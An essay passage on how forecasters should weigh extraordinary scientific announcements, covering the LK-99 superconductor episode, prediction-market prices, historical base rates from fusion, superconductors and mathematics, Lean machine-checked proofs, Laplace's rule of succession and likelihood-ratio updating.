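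Ordinary magnetism also explained the levitation. In the Korean video, one edge of the sample stayed on the magnet, whereas a superconductor levitating over a magnet can spin freely and will even hang beneath it. Derrick VanGennep, a former condensed-matter researcher at Harvard, glued iron filings to a pellet of compressed graphite and filmed it behaving the same way. The Peking University group then found that its own LK-99 samples were ferromagnetic, like iron. The magnet lifted one end of a sample but could not raise the whole piece.

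### How copper sulfide imitates a superconductor

The drop in resistance came from an impurity, copper sulfide (Cu₂S), not from ferromagnetism. For every part of LK-99, the reaction used to make it leaves 17 parts of copper and five of sulfur, some of which combine to form copper sulfide. The Korean team had reported copper sulfide in its sample.

Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois who studies copper sulfide, recognized the figure of 104.8 °C. "I was like, wait a minute, I know this temperature," he told Garisto. Copper sulfide changes its crystal structure at about that temperature. As it cools, its atoms shift from a hexagonal pattern to a less symmetrical one, called monoclinic, that conducts electricity much better. If copper sulfide carries a good part of the current in a sample, the sample's resistance drops sharply at nearly the temperature that the Korean team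 gave for superconductivity. The University of Illinois (2023) quoted a description of this as "an important confounding effect".

Zhu and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested the idea, first on a pellet of commercial copper sulfide with no LK-99 in it. Its resistivity fell 2,300-fold, from 13.7 ohm-centimetres at 385.6 K to 0.006 at 381.5 K. On a graph with a linear scale, the lower value is indistinguishable from zero.

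They then made LK-99 with two amounts of the impurity. The resistivity of a sample that was about 70 percent copper sulfide dropped sharply at around 370 K, with a magnetic transition at 375 K. A sample with about 5 percent had a jump in resistivity at around the same temperature. Neither reached zero resistance, and below 100 K the resistivity of the 70 percent sample rose again as it cooled, as a semiconductor's does.

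Zhu and colleagues also recommended that Lee's team measure its own samples during both cooling and warming, a simple test that could help distinguish copper sulfide's transition from superconductivity. Copper sulfide's transition is first-order, like the freezing of water, and happens at a different temperature during cooling than during warming. In the pure pellet, the gap was 13.1 degrees. The onset of superconductivity without a magnetic field is a second-order transition and has no such gap.

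Habamahoro and colleagues, at the University of Houston, compared samples with and without the copper sulfide impurity. They made two samples by routes close to the Korean recipe, and both contained the impurity. They made a third by a different route that used no sulfur in the final steps, and X-rays detected no copper sulfide in it. One of the samples with the impurity reproduced, at least qualitatively, all the reported electrical and magnetic anomalies except the partial levitation. The third sample showed none of them, and its resistivity was above 10¹¹ ohm-centimetres, at least 50 trillion times the value that the Korean team reported below the transition. Pure copper sulfide also showed the magnetic change, the resistance drop and the voltage jumps.

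The Max Planck group grew single crystals by a method that kept sulfur out, and determined their composition as Pb₈.₈Cu₁.₂P₆O₂₅. Although these crystals contained copper, they were transparent and purple, with resistances in the millions of ohms. The changed recipe might have failed to put copper into the crystal, but this result makes that unlikely to matter.

The Houston work also explained the evidence that had most impressed online observers. On 30 July the commentator Danielle Fong had argued that the graph of voltage against current was deep in "fraud or superconduct" territory, because nobody could get it by accident. In the Houston sample, the rising current heated the material until the copper sulfide changed structure and the resistance jumped. The graph was therefore genuine, but it did not show a superconductor losing its superconductivity. A forecaster who had accepted Fong's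 two options and thought the authors honest would have become almost certain of a discovery. Yudkowsky had asked readers for other explanations of the same graph. He had meant to calculate the odds numerically, but gave up because he was too unsure of some of the critical quantities.

### Partial successes and the authors' later claims

A few groups reported results in LK-99's favour. The Huazhong video was the most popular, but the flake was only micrometres across and did not float free, so it left the same doubt as the Korean video. Southeast University's claim looked stronger. The resistance of one piece, from one of four synthesis attempts, fell from 0.1 ohm at room temperature to the equipment's noise level, about 10 millionths of an ohm, at 110 K. But in a small sample, an ordinary good conductor can also have a resistance that low. The group saw no Meissner effect, and 110 K is −163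 °C, so even a sound result would not have confirmed the Korean claim. In its next paper, the group proposed that the strange readings came from the way current flows through an uneven material.

In early 2024, researchers at several Chinese institutes and a Japanese university reported a possible Meissner effect up to 250 K in a modified version of the compound. Tom's Hardware's *New research reinforces the possibility of LK-99 room temperature superconductivity* gave the report wide publicity. The sample repelled a very weak magnetic field, but a field eight times stronger attracted it. Its magnetic response also depended on how it had been cooled, a memory effect that can occur in superconductors and in disordered magnets known as glasses. *Glassy magnetic freezing of interacting clusters in LK-99-family materials* (2026) examines this kind of magnetism in the same family of compounds.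 Without evidence of zero resistance in the same sample, magnetism was the more likely explanation.

Testing the original samples could have settled much of the question, but the Korean committee never received them. According to Asia Business Daily, the society that set up the committee asked for the samples at the end of July 2023, and the company replied that it would send them two to four weeks after peer review. The committee therefore relied on eight domestic laboratories that followed the published recipe, according to Asia Business Daily's *Superconductivity Society Verification Committee*. None of them found superconductivity at room or low temperature, and most results suggested an insulator. Some samples changed resistivity sharply at around 100 °C, but Daum's *LK-99 not superconductor, says Korean review committee* (2023) reports that purer samples had no such transition.

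The authors did not accept the verdict. Kwon said that week that he still believed LK-99 was a superconductor, and that nobody could test the claim properly within several months. In January 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Seok-bae, Director of Quantum Energy Research Institute, Appears at First Public Event*, Lee apologized for problems with the preprint but said peer review was continuing. In March 2024 Hyun-Tak Kim told the American Physical Society that a related material, which he called PCPOSOS, was a room-temperature superconductor.

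No independent laboratory has confirmed either claim. *Climbing the ladder* (2025), a search for promising compounds in the same family, treats the claim as refuted and calls attempts to replicate LK-99 "virtually a closed chapter". Later work, such as *Competing Magnetic Ground States in Copper-Doped Pb10P6O25* (2026), concerns the material's magnetism. Researchers have continued to look for better superconductors in other materials. In July 2026, *Physicists Just Set a New World Record For Superconductors* (Irving, 2026) reported a new temperature record at normal pressure, but superconductors still need either extreme cold or extreme pressure.

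### What the markets asked, and at what price

On 31 July 2023, Scott Alexander wrote in *Surely Nobody’s Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that two very large prediction markets on LK-99 were within one percentage point of each other. A reader of the blog put the probability at 25 to 30 percent. Prices then climbed, and according to Alexander's later post *Mantic Monday 8/28/23*, they peaked in the 40s on Manifold and in the 40s to 50s on Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet real money. A Polymarket share cost 14 cents when the Chinese Academy of Sciences posted its copper sulfide paper, according to a participant in the forum thread *Full levitation?* By 28 August the markets were at 5 to 10 percent.

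Accounts differ on how high Manifold's odds peaked. A Manifold employee who posts as akrolsmir wrote that the main question stayed "well below 40%", though he may have meant its typical level rather than its peak.

The questions sounded alike but asked for different things:

| Question | What counted as yes | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, first replication | The first independent attempt confirms the discovery | 10 percent |
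| Manifold, main question | A convincing demonstration of superconductivity in LK-99 at room temperature and pressure before 2025, with no need for peer review | 40s at its peak |
| Polymarket | Unaffiliated researchers replicate the paper's results at least twice by 31 December 2023 | 40s to 50s at its peak |
| Metaculus, peer review | A peer-reviewed replication confirms the discovery before 2025 | 0.1 percent at the end |

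Metaculus forecasters gave lower odds than the bettors, a gap Alexander attributed mainly to the wording of the questions. The Metaculus question concerned the first replication, which could easily fail even for a real superconductor if the compound was hard to make well. Suppose a forecaster gave LK-99 a 25 percent chance of being real and thought that a real effect would appear in the first attempt 40 percent of the time. That forecaster's answer should be 10 percent (0.25 × 0.4) on Metaculus and close to 25 percent on a question about any replication. Those figures roughly match the prices at the end of July, without any disagreement about the physics. Alexander later added that individual Metaculus forecasts had otherwise mirrored the markets.

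The 0.1 percent on the peer-review question is not comparable with the others, because Metaculus' *Will any peer-reviewed replication attempt before 2025 confirm the discovery of room-temperature* (2023) ran until the end of 2024, long after the science was clear. Requiring peer review does lower the odds on a question with a near deadline, since journals are slow, but this figure mostly reflects the evidence of the intervening 17 months.

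Read literally, Polymarket's rule could have allowed two refutations to settle the question as yes. The rule, which nishio copied out in *Polymarket* on 15 August 2023, required two independent replications of the "results" of the first preprint. Zhu and colleagues reproduced the sharp drop in resistivity, and the Houston group reproduced almost everything, but both concluded that LK-99 was not a superconductor.

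The creator of the main Manifold question had seen this danger by 27 July. He required the three physical signs of superconductivity, not just a second group obtaining the same doubtful data. He also planned to wait weeks or months before accepting a positive preprint, so that others could look for errors or fraud. Researchers could remove impurities from LK-99, but a version with other elements substituted, such as gold for copper, would count only with overwhelming expert support. The question resolved no on 2 January 2025.

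Manifold also had a market on whether LK-99 superconducted at any temperature and pressure. A yes on the main question would almost certainly have meant a yes on this one, so this market's price should have been at least as high. If it was lower, a trader could have bet on the difference without any view on LK-99.

### Were the prices reasonable?

Alexander argued on 28 August that the markets had been "dumb", following media excitement while the best physicists he knew were sceptical throughout. He had bet against LK-99 and made about $30. On Manifold, he pointed out, the biggest bettors on no included a superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and several of the site's most successful traders, while the biggest bettors on yes had no comparable records. Polymarket and Kalshi, which use real money, had made the same mistake, so play money wasn't to blame.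 Informed traders had bet too little to outweigh people who wanted the discovery to be real.

LK-99's failure cannot by itself show that the betting price of 45 percent was wrong. If 45 percent was the correct probability, LK-99 still had a 55 percent chance of failing, compared with 95 percent if the correct figure was 5 percent. The failure therefore favours the lower figure by 95 to 55, or about 1.7 to 1, which is weak evidence that the price was too high.

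Alexander's own earlier column also counts somewhat against him. On 31 July he had called LK-99 "a really difficult question without an obvious prior" and took the agreement between the two large markets as a sign that they were working. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made a similar criticism of the markets in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, and a commenter there attributed it to hindsight. He argued that many experts had found the claim plausible, since otherwise laboratories across China would not have raced to test it. The race is weaker evidence than he suggested, because a laboratory with a furnace could test the claim in days and a positive result would have made it famous, so the attempt was worth making even at odds of one in 50.

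The case against the prices is stronger when it rests on what moved them rather than on the outcome. Yudkowsky recorded a large jump immediately after a popular online account presented Griffin's calculation as a major confirmation, then a crash once specialists had looked at it. From the end of July to the peak, the price rose from roughly 27 to 45 percent, which more than doubles the odds. The news during those days included a calculation that a specialist considered very weak evidence, a video of a flake that did not float free, and a failed replication in India. That news did not justify doubling the odds, and a forecaster could have said so at the time.

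The mix of traders also fits Alexander's account. Manifold told its investors that LK-99 was its largest growth event ever and had helped bring 277,000 unique visitors in 30 days. The employee akrolsmir, who made the largest profit on the main question, conceded that the market had been "consistently overoptimistic" and that new arrivals from Twitter had outweighed experienced traders for a week or so. The admission is more credible because it was awkward for an employee to make. Experienced traders did push the price down, but not far enough. Twice as many people bet on yes as on no, though akrolsmir estimated that each bettor on no had put in about three times as much on average.

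Some people also treated the excitement as evidence. One reader of Astral Codex Ten first thought LK-99 was a scam, then noticed that superconductor stocks were soaring and that prediction markets gave it a real chance. Another answered that traders would see the rising stocks and infer that somebody knew something. When share prices, market odds and social media all respond to the same few posts, their agreement adds almost no evidence. The same applies to the agreement between markets that had reassured Alexander in July.

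As defenders of the markets point out, the odds corrected within weeks and the people who bet on hype lost their money. The correction matters to anyone who consulted the price in late August, but it is weaker evidence that the price was useful in the first days of August, when a forecaster most needed help. By the time Polymarket fell to 14 cents, the copper sulfide paper was public and anyone could read the explanation for free.

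Defenders also expect larger markets to do better, because more uninformed traders attract more informed ones. Hoel answered that the LK-99 market had drawn more trading than an earlier one on a superconductivity paper in *Nature*, but had produced worse predictions. Two markets are too few to establish a pattern, but LK-99 shows that a surge of new money can move a price away from the evidence for at least a week. A price in the 20s at the end of July was generous but defensible. The rise to the 40s or 50s a few days later was unjustified, and a forecaster who had read the resistivity figures in the preprints had good reason to bet against it.

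## Estimating how often such announcements are true

A forecaster who thought 45 percent was too high for LK-99 needed a different starting figure, such as the share of comparable earlier announcements that proved true. The forecaster has to decide which kinds of announcements are comparable before listing any cases. Anyone who starts by recalling examples will mostly recall scandals and get a low base rate, whatever the true rate is.

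The forecaster also has to decide what counts as true. In June 1993 the mathematician Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Checking exposed a gap, which Wiles repaired in September 1994. The theorem is true, but the 1993 announcement was false because Wiles did not yet have a working proof. The case therefore counts as a success in an estimate of how often announced theorems are true, but not of how often announced proofs work.

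### Flight, fusion and superconductors

Outside mathematics, the time needed to settle a claim has varied enormously. Physicists accepted the 2022 fusion ignition result at once, but the Wright brothers were not generally believed until more than four years after their first flight.

| Claim | Announced | How others tested it | Time to verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright brothers: powered, controlled flight | December 1903 | Public flights in France and the US | 4 years 8 months | True |
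| Richter: controlled fusion in Argentina | March 1951 | Inspection with separate detectors | 18 months | False |
| ZETA: fusion in a hot gas, Britain | January 1958 | Measurement of the neutrons' directions | 4 months | Withdrawn |
| T-3: a Soviet fusion machine at about 10 million K | August 1968 | Laser measurements by a visiting British team | 15 months | True |
| Bednorz and Müller: a ceramic that superconducts at about 30 K | September 1986 | Other laboratories made the material | About 3 months | True |
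| Assorted superconductors at very high temperatures | Since the late 1980s | Repeat measurements | Varies, often no formal verdict | None confirmed |
| Taleyarkhan: fusion in collapsing bubbles | March 2002 | A second detector, then outside replications | Months for the first failure, 6 years for a misconduct finding | False |
| Dias: superconductivity at 15 °C and extreme pressure | October 2020 | Reanalysis of the data | 23 months | Retracted |
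| National Ignition Facility: more fusion energy out than laser energy in | December 2022 | Outside review, then a repeat shot | Accepted at once, repeated within 8 months | True |
| Dias: superconductivity at 21 °C and moderate pressure | March 2023 | Other laboratories' samples, co-authors' complaints | 8 months | Retracted |

Argentina's president, Juan Perón, announced in 1951 that the Austrian-born scientist Ronald Richter had achieved controlled fusion on a lake island in the Andes. The work cost close to €250 million in today's money, according to *Proyecto Huemul*, a history published by the international fusion project ITER. Richter fed hydrogen into an electric arc and used Geiger counter readings as his evidence of fusion. Within two months, the Viennese physicist Hans Thirring put the odds against the claim at 99 to 1.

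Perón sent inspectors in September 1952. One of them, José Antonio Balseiro, pointed out that fusion needed about 40 million kelvin and that the arc could reach 100,000 at most. Richter's detectors gave a reading at every discharge, even with no fuel present, while the inspectors' own detectors detected nothing.

ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at the Harwell laboratory, emitted neutrons, and its team's paper in *Nature* was cautious about their source. But at the press conference, reporters kept pressing Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, until he said he was "90 percent certain" that they came from fusion. Basil Rose, who worked in the same hangar, then measured the neutrons' directions. Neutrons from a uniformly hot gas should show no preferred direction, but these did, and it reversed when the operators reversed the current. This meant that electric fields were driving the nuclei into collisions.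 A forecaster who counts only papers would leave ZETA out, even though a Nobel laureate made a false announcement about it at a press conference.

Rusi Taleyarkhan's group at Oak Ridge National Laboratory made the bubble fusion claim, reporting neutrons and tritium from a liquid containing deuterium. *Science* published the claim even though two colleagues at Oak Ridge had already repeated the experiment with a better detector and found no significant excess of neutrons. Taleyarkhan moved to Purdue University, which found him guilty of misconduct in 2008, partly for presenting work from his own laboratory as independent confirmation.

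Nobody has kept a full list of doubtful claims about superconductors, but there are so many that physicists joke about "unidentified superconducting objects", or USOs. In a typical case, resistance drops suddenly in one sample but not in the next.

The two papers by Ranga Dias of the University of Rochester were far more prominent, since *Nature* published both. The first claimed superconductivity in a compound of carbon, sulfur and hydrogen at about 2.6 million atmospheres. Critics showed that the magnetic data looked wrong, and *Nature* retracted the paper because the team had subtracted background noise using an undisclosed procedure. The second claimed superconductivity in a lutetium compound at about 10,000 atmospheres, a pressure many more laboratories could reach. A group at Nanjing University reported within about a week that a similar material did not superconduct. An American group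 reported supporting measurements, but on a sample from Dias's laboratory. Eight of the 11 authors then asked for a retraction, and a university investigation concluded in 2024 that Dias had committed research misconduct.

### True announcements that people doubted

The Wright brothers flew in December 1903 and made much longer flights in 1905, but then stopped flying until 1908 and refused to show the aircraft to buyers without a contract. *Scientific American* wrote of its "fabled performances" in January 1906, and the Paris edition of the *New York Herald* asked whether the brothers were "fliers or liars". Wilbur Wright settled the matter in August 1908 by flying in front of a crowd near Le Mans. Richter, whose claim was false, had also been secretive. Secrecy alone is therefore only modest evidence against a claim, and it is weaker evidence when the announcer has something to sell.

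Expert doubt has a mixed record as well. The Princeton physicist Lyman Spitzer correctly calculated that ZETA could not have heated its gas as quickly as the British believed, but ten years later he wrongly doubted the temperature reported for the Soviet T-3. Soviet physicists settled that dispute by inviting a British team to Moscow to measure the temperature with its own lasers.

Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, had much less trouble convincing other physicists. Their paper's title claimed only "possible" superconductivity, and the material was easy to make. A Tokyo group confirmed the effect before the end of 1986, and they won the Nobel Prize the next year. Other laboratories tend to confirm a real effect quickly when the material is easy to make, so the lack of confirmations after LK-99's first weeks was strong evidence against it.

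No other laboratory had a laser capable of repeating the shot at the National Ignition Facility in California, so the case rested on several kinds of instrument, outside reviewers who saw the data before the announcement, and a second success in July 2023. The claim was also narrow. The lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and fusion released 3.15, but the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, so an announcement of a working power source would have been false. *Acerca de los avances en fusión nuclear anunciados recientemente* (Caro and Mariscotti, 2023) discusses the ignition result alongside its historical links to Richter's project. Both announcements came from governments, but only the American one came with measurements that outsiders had examined.

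### How the answer changes with the class

Nine of the cases are single announcements, and cold fusion and LK-99 bring the total to 11. The base rate depends on which of the 11 the forecaster considers comparable.

| Class | True cases | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 announcements | 4 of 11 | 36 percent |
| Fusion | 2 of 6 | 33 percent |
| Fusion by an unfamiliar method from a small team | 0 of 3 | 0 percent |
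| Record-breaking superconductors | 1 of 4 | 25 percent |
| Record-breaking superconductors, including an assumed 20 USOs | 1 of 24 | 4 percent |
| Room-temperature superconductors, without USOs | 0 of 3 | 0 percent |

The 36 percent figure is nearly useless as a forecast because the 11 cases are famous ones rather than a random sample. Unidentified superconducting objects (USOs) make the largest difference. Including 20 of these obscure failures cuts the base rate for superconductors from 25 to 4 percent, and there could be many more than 20. They should be counted when judging a new claim of room-temperature superconductivity from a little-known group, because the obscure claims are the ones it most resembles.

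Publication in a famous journal does little to separate true claims from false ones. *Science* published the bubble fusion paper and *Nature* published both Dias papers, while Bednorz and Müller published their real discovery in the less prominent *Zeitschrift für Physik B*. Four papers are too few to show that claims in prestigious journals are less likely to be true, but they give no reason to think such claims are much more likely to be true.

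### Mathematics before machine checking

Anyone with the training can check a mathematical proof by reading it, without laboratory equipment. Mathematics also has an unusually complete list of failures. The P versus NP problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Woeginger's *The P-versus-NP page* (2016) lists 116 entries from 1986 to September 2016, nearly all of them claimed answers. Only one listed paper had passed peer review, been thoroughly checked by experts and gained general acceptance, and it proved only that one approach to the problem could not work.

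Of the last 20 entries, 13 claimed that P equals NP and seven that it does not, so at least seven were wrong whatever the answer is. One author claimed both answers within eight months. Another withdrew his proof a month after posting it and explained why the method could not work. The list shows that the claims never won acceptance, but most entries have no recorded refutation.

Experts stopped looking for the errors because the work was tedious and new proofs kept arriving. The list had 43 entries when Schneier (2008), in *P = NP?*, advised readers to ignore such papers, and it then grew by about nine a year. The post *debunking proofs* (2009), on the theorists' blog Computational Complexity, explained that for most people in the field, refuting these proofs was not worth the time.

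Aaronson's *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong* suggests a quick test that can replace a full reading, which is to ask why the argument fails for 2SAT, a problem that resembles the hard problems but has a known fast solution. If the same argument would show that 2SAT has no fast solution, the argument must be wrong. Aaronson was fairly sure that this test had refuted every attempt he had seen. In August 2017, Norbert Blum of the University of Bonn announced a proof that attracted serious attention. Slashdot's *Mathematicians Race To Debunk German Man* reported the first doubts, and Blum conceded the error within three weeks.

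Aaronson also warns against judging by credentials, and attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis support his warning. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Thomas Stieltjes announced a proof in 1885 but never produced it. Louis de Branges announced one in 2004, and Michael Atiyah, a winner of the Fields Medal, announced another in 2018. Neither convinced specialists. Anyone relying on track records would have had reason to believe de Branges, who had proved another famous conjecture in 1984 after colleagues doubted him.

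Human referees could also fail to confirm a correct proof. Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998. After years of work, the referees said only that they were 99 percent certain it was correct. Hales and his collaborators finished a computer-checked version in 2014.

### What machine checking adds

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) explains that a formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that a computer usually checks them. Most of the recent proofs use the programming language Lean.

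On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional paper. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct, after four checks:

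- The Lean statement of the hypothesis was the right one.
- The code compiled, and dozens of people obtained the same exported proof.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
- Several independently written programs accepted the exported proof.

The first check was easy because the statement came from Mathlib, Lean's library of expert-checked mathematics, and not from Alpöge. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it 16 months earlier. Like a well-written resolution criterion, it was fixed by other people before anyone knew the outcome.

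The other checks were quick. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. By that evening, two independently written checkers had accepted the whole proof, one of them in under 28 minutes.

Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that failed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year, but said Alpöge's was different because he was a serious number theorist and had released code that a computer could check. The code was much the stronger of the two reasons, since Atiyah and de Branges were more eminent than Alpöge and had still been wrong.

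An announcer's assurance that the code compiles deserves far less trust. Logan (2025) told Lean users that his formalization of the Riemann hypothesis compiled fully and contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step. Another claimant in the same forum's Zulip Chat Archive gave similar assurances and added that the code used no new axioms, but the problem stayed open. Code can compile without proving the hypothesis if its final theorem is weaker than the hypothesis or assumes the hard part.

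Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how a theorem can be misstated in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. A careless version of the theorem that allows zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept that version as a statement but will never accept a proof of it. The post also discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 290 of the results came with Lean code, but for about 38 of those the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. A reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "a computer has checked the main result" would have been wrong for about 13 percent of those results.

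A completed check is much stronger evidence than an assurance. Suppose a forecaster gives a new proof of a famous conjecture a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct. If 90 percent of true announcements and 10 percent of false ones include a promise that the code compiles, the promise has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability to about 0.9 percent. Now suppose strangers run all four checks and the proof passes. If 90 percent of correct proofs and one in a million false ones would pass, the likelihood ratio is 900,000 and the probability rises to 99.9 percent.

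If one false proof in 10,000 could pass, the same calculation would give only 90 percent, so it mattered that people ran several checkers written in different languages. Xena notes that Lean had a flaw that could have let a false proof through. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof came with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the postdoctoral fellow Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a result because Lean accepted it is still basically an appeal to authority. He believes such results but says he doesn't know they are true until he has studied them himself. That is a reasonable standard for mathematical understanding, but a forecaster needs only a reliable probability. For that purpose, Lean's verdict, which dozens of strangers can test on their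 own computers, is much better evidence than a famous professor's word.

Checking can also require a lot of computing power. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores. Still, the effort was tiny compared with the years that referees spent on Hales's proof.

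When a result is easy to check, the lack of a check is also a reason for doubt. Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September that mathematicians had begun using Lean to establish that they had a theorem before writing it up, and that one had held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. As that habit spreads, a dramatic announcement without Lean code becomes more suspicious than it would have been in 2018. But the P versus NP record does not apply to every such paper. By mid-November, critics and readers had forced OpenAI to retract only three of its roughly 400 papers without Lean code, all because of one sign error. More errors may turn up, but readers would probably have noticed a failure rate close to that of Woeginger's list.

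### When every past case was false

A forecaster who finds 20 comparable announcements, all false, should not conclude that the next one has no chance. The standard remedy, which goes back to the 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, treats the true success rate as unknown. Call it θ, and suppose that before seeing any cases the forecaster considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. This is a uniform prior. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − θ)ⁿ, so the probability that the next announcement is true is

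∫ θ(1 − θ)ⁿ dθ ÷ ∫ (1 − θ)ⁿ dθ

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The first equals 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) and the second equals 1/(n + 1). Dividing them leaves

1/(n + 2)

Twenty failures therefore give a probability of 1/22, or about 4.5 percent. Three failures give 20 percent, and 110 give just under 1 percent. If s of N past cases were true, the formula becomes (s + 1)/(N + 2), so the superconductor class, with one success in 24 cases, gives 2/26, or 7.7 percent, instead of 4 percent.

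The estimate is an average over many possible rates, and 20 cases do not narrow them down much. If 10 percent of such announcements were true, all 20 would still be false about 12 percent of the time.

The uniform prior is generous to new claims. With no cases, it gives a 50 percent chance that a claim is true, which is too high for a claim of tabletop fusion. Suppose instead that the forecaster starts at 10 percent, given the weight of one success in ten earlier cases. Twenty failures then lower the estimate to 1/30, or 3.3 percent, close to the uniform prior's 4.5 percent. After only three failures, the estimates are 7.7 percent with this prior and 20 percent with the uniform one. The choice of prior matters most when there are few cases, as is usual with breakthrough announcements.

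The formula also assumes that the cases are independent once the success rate is known. Those on Woeginger's list are not, since some authors appear several times with versions of the same idea. Twenty failures by five people who each repeat one mistake are closer to five cases than to 20, and for five failures the formula gives 14 percent.

Finally, the formula requires the success rate to stay the same. If 50 false proofs of the Riemann hypothesis had preceded Alpöge's, the formula would have given his announcement a 1/52 chance of being true, or about 2 percent. One success doesn't prove that figure wrong. But the earlier claimants worked without capable AI, and most offered nothing a computer could check, so by November 2026 their record was a poor guide to an announcement like his.

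### Why remembered failures bias the count

People remember spectacular failures as announcements, but forget that successes were ever announced once they become ordinary technology. Suppose 20 of 100 announcements were true, and a forecaster remembers a quarter of those and half of the 80 false ones. The forecaster's list would contain five successes and 40 failures, giving a base rate of 11 percent instead of 20.

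A list drawn from memory can also make superconductivity claims look too successful, because hardly anyone remembers dull failures, such as a resistance drop that disappeared the following week. A forecaster can't tell whether this error is larger than the opposite one by thinking harder about the same famous examples.

The better remedy is to use a list compiled before the outcomes were known. Woeginger added claims as readers sent them in, and a correct proof would have gone on the same list as the failures. For a physical technology, a forecaster could collect every claim of a new record in a chosen set of journals or preprint categories over ten years, then look up what happened to each. Unresolved claims need their own column, because a forecaster who counted them as false in the summer of 1908 would have wrongly included the Wright brothers' claim to have flown.

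## Updating on a new announcement step by step

After choosing a base rate, a forecaster multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence:

final odds = base-rate odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3 …

The announcement usually comes first, followed by early reports from other laboratories, then slower replications with proper controls, and sometimes another explanation of the original data. Each likelihood ratio must be conditional on the earlier evidence. If the announcers release a second video of the same sample, its ratio is close to 1, because they could film the sample again whether or not the claim was true.

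The starting odds can matter more than the evidence. *Beyond p values* (2016) discusses a telepathy experiment whose result is 50 times more likely if telepathy is real than if the subject is guessing. Someone who gave telepathy a 50 percent chance before the experiment ends at 98 percent, while someone who gave it 1 percent ends at 34 percent.

### What the announcement itself adds

The base rate already accounts for an announcement having been made, so only features that distinguish this announcement from others in its class should move the odds. If the forecaster compiled the base rate from claims announced at press conferences, the fact that this claim was also announced at one has a likelihood ratio of 1.

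**A press conference before a paper.** The physicist Robert Park (2003) wrote *The Seven Warning Signs of Bogus Science* to help American judges screen expert testimony. The first sign is that a claim is pitched directly to the media, as cold fusion was. But Park noted that Ian Wilmut announced the cloning of a sheep just as publicly, and gave enough detail for other scientists to judge the work. The ratio therefore depends on how much data comes with the press conference. It might be 1/2 if there are no data, and close to 1 if there are plenty.

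Park's other signs include working in isolation and an effect at the very limit of detection. He warned that a legitimate claim could show several of them. Multiplying the full penalties for each sign would also be a mistake, because the signs aren't independent. People who work alone, for example, are more likely to bypass peer review.

**Missing controls.** The ratio depends on how easily the announcers could have run the test. If a team has had a material for years and could measure its heat capacity in days, a missing measurement suggests the team was careless or disliked the result. A physicist replying to Yudkowsky's *my current lk99 questions* asked why the Korean team had not taken better-looking data if the effect was real. Another pointed out that Bednorz and Müller had made a more cautious claim on clearer evidence.

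**The announcers' record.** A past retraction on the same subject is much more informative than the announcers' general fame. If 1 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones come from people with such a retraction, it divides the odds that the new claim is true by 10. The record should count most when outsiders can't check the data themselves.

**What the announcers gain.** The economist Robin Hanson's *A Model of Extraordinary Claims* describes someone who predicts the size of a disaster and is rewarded for both accuracy and attention. This person overestimates the size by an amount proportional to the reward for attention. Listeners should subtract that amount, and separately lower the estimate because large disasters are rare.

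The gain that matters is what the announcers would keep if the claim proved false. Ambition alone barely changes the odds that a claim is true, because almost anyone would like a Nobel Prize and a false claim is unlikely to win one. A company that can raise money before anyone tests its material has a stronger motive to announce too early.

**Agreement with theory.** A favourable calculation is weak evidence if most failed candidates would also get one. Yudkowsky suggested that LK-99's makers might have deliberately searched for the type of material that gets such results. Theory is more useful against a claim when a well-tested theory predicts an effect that doesn't appear, as with the neutrons missing from cold fusion experiments.

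**Videos.** A video can support a claim while supporting a rival explanation more. The physicist who asked about the data called LK-99's magnetic behaviour evidence for superconductivity, but "even better evidence that it's a non-superconducting strong diamagnet". Suppose a sample has a 2 percent chance of being a superconductor, a 20 percent chance of being some other unusual magnetic material, and a 78 percent chance of being neither. A superconductor or another unusual magnetic material would produce a video of partial levitation 60 percent of the time, and a sample that is neither would do so 10 percent of the time. The video is then about 3 times as likely if the sample is a superconductor as if it isn't. Seeing it raises the chance of a superconductor to about 6 percent and the chance of another unusual magnetic material to about 57 percent.

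### What other laboratories add

An outside report strongly supports a claim only if it confirms that same claim. Besides Southeast University's result at 110 K, *On the Experimental Evidence for Possible Superconductivity in LK99* (2023) mentions a report of levitation with a transition at about 325 K, also below the claimed 400 K. Differences in composition could shift the temperature somewhat, but reports this far apart support the original claim much less than one report of zero resistance near 400 K would.

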